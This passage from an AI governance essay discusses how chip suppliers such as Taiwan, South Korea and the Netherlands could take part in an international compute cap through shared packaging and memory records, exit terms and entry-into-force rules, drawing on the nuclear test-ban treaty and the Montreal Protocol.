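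A supplier can demand no more for its cooperation than the United States and China would lose by managing without it. The two powers could therefore limit its demands by having a second source for whatever it supplies. South Korea's memory records provide a rough check on how many processors Taiwan has packaged, and Taiwan's packaging records show roughly how much memory the chips used. If either set of records were enough to start the cap, neither government could demand much for being the last to agree. EUV machines have no second source, so the Netherlands would keep its bargaining power over chipmaking equipment.

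### The case for having suppliers there at the start

Inspectors cannot count past shipments. Until supplier records arrived, China would also have to limit its AI development while relying on the US government's account of American chips.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team gives another reason for bringing many countries in early. Members have to monitor every country outside the agreement, and at the beginning there are more such countries and fewer members to share the cost. Companies outside the agreement can also undercut members' companies, which then have a reason to lobby against joining. The team thinks that if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete without replacements.

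However, Washington can already compel the suppliers to do much of this. Under any of the four orders, it could use its export law from the first day to stop a third country from buying a large cluster, and it could ask TSMC for detailed information about its customers. Washington might therefore think that a supplier's signature would add little and delay the agreement.

That argument is convincing for exports to third countries, but much less so for checking American companies, because the US government would be collecting evidence against its own companies. Washington could use the same legal power to help solve this problem. Most of TSMC's largest AI customers are American, and the US government could order them to let TSMC send their purchase records directly to the inspectors. The suppliers would not have to join for this to work, though their governments would have to allow the disclosure.

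### If a supplier leaves

The MIRI draft lets any party withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year, the withdrawing party must give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After it leaves, other parties may use sanctions, cyber operations or force if it tries to build superintelligence.

These terms would suit a country that had bought all its chips from abroad. For Taiwan, they would mean disabling TSMC's factories. The other parties would then lose most of their chip supply, so they would be reluctant to enforce the terms. Taiwan would also be very unlikely to accept them. A supplier's exit terms should let it keep its factories, but require it to hand over all records up to the last day and maintain its export conditions for a fixed period.

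The length of that period is open to debate. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for an agreement much like MIRI's. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to reach the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a signatory should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is a fairly short notice period for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a survey Finke cites.

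Finke assumes that NATO's members and China sign, which would bring in the Netherlands but leave out Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He also assumes that the signatories cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's purchases. If suppliers shared their records and refused unmonitored buyers, signatories would have much more warning, and a longer notice period would be safer. The suppliers should probably give a year's notice, because the other signatories would need at least that long to arrange another way of counting chips.

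Under parallel undertakings, a government could leave more easily because it would have promised less, but its departure would also do less damage. If Taiwan stopped sending packaging records, inspectors could still estimate a rough upper limit on production from South Korea's memory records. If ASML's records stopped, inspectors would know less about new machines but would still have their list of the old ones.

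### Deciding when the agreement starts

Treaties usually say how many governments must ratify before the rules apply. This choice largely determines who can hold up the start.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows the danger of making an agreement depend on a long list of countries. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force thirty years later, because 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors at the time, must ratify it first. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023.

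The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring system already works. A preparatory commission runs more than 300 stations that monitor for explosions or sample the air, and they detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. But nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. Supplier record-keeping could similarly start under a preparatory body while governments were still negotiating the rest of a compute limit.

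The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, made its start depend on market share instead of a list of named countries. It needed at least 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals in 1986. Several combinations of countries could have reached that total, and enough governments ratified for the treaty to start on schedule in January 1989.

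Proposals for compute limits have paid less attention to which states must join before a treaty takes effect. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that a 10²⁴ FLOP limit take effect 60 days after the second ratification. Any two states could therefore bring it into force, even if neither had any AI chips. The MIRI draft sets its deadlines relative to the day it enters into force but has no article on when that happens.

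Copying the Montreal rule would not work for chips, because production is too concentrated. Taiwan packages roughly nine-tenths of the world's AI computing capacity, and China makes perhaps 5%. If members had to account for two-thirds of production, Taiwan alone could block the agreement. Beijing would also see the rule as a requirement that Taiwan join.

A better rule would count records instead of members. It might say that the cap starts 30 days after all of these conditions are met:

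1. The United States and China have both ratified.
2. Inspectors are receiving records for at least 75% of the AI computing capacity produced in the previous four quarters.
3. A chip counts towards that share if inspectors have either its packaging record or the record of the memory inside it, whichever government or company sent it.

Coverage would then have to reach 95% within six months and 99% within a year. If it did not, either power could suspend the cap.

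South Korea sells about 83% of high-bandwidth memory, so its records might be enough to start the cap without Taiwan's. Taiwan's records would also be enough on their own, so neither country could block the start alone. Together they might cover about 98%, if chips packaged outside Taiwan use the same mix of memory suppliers as those packaged there. Reaching 99% would also require records from Chinese factories, so China could not benefit from the suppliers' data for long while withholding its own production records.

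The percentages are illustrative, and the Korean figure is a share of sales by value, which may differ from its share of chips. Someone would also have to estimate total production, and the two powers might disagree about the estimate. The Montreal Protocol avoided such disputes by using consumption in a past year, but AI chip production grows too fast for an old baseline to be useful.

Starting with records for 75% of the chips would be tolerable only if the cap were high, and only for a few months, because anyone hiding chips would take them from the 25% without records.

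### What has to start on day one

| Task | When it should start | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve old sales records | When talks open | Companies may delete them or lose track of resales |
| Count processors and memory stacks | On or before the first day of the cap | Nobody can observe the same shipment later |
| Refuse chips to unmonitored buyers | When governments announce the cap | Buyers would otherwise stock up |
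| List installed chipmaking machines | Within a few months | Machines are large and last for years |
| Agree on limits for new machines | Within the first year | The effect is slow, but factories order years ahead |
| Give suppliers votes | After a year or two | The count does not depend on them |
| Offer full membership | When each government is ready | Separate undertakings can do the work until then |

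The suppliers could have non-voting seats from the start, as the MIRI draft allows. This would let Dutch or Korean officials object to an unworkable rule before their companies had to follow it.

When the suppliers do get votes, those votes should probably cover how factories and trade secrets are treated, but not the level of the cap. Finke warns that companies with a financial interest in advanced AI would work hard to satisfy any condition for relaxing a limit, whatever its purpose. Chipmakers would have such an interest, and a government that depends on their taxes might vote to raise the cap. The suppliers could still ask for a veto over production quotas, since a two-member council could otherwise suddenly cut their main export.

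Full membership can come last. The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean parliaments might take years to approve a treaty that gives foreign inspectors access to their most valuable companies. Taiwan may never become a member, but it could send serial numbers from its packaging lines to the United States and China from the first day.
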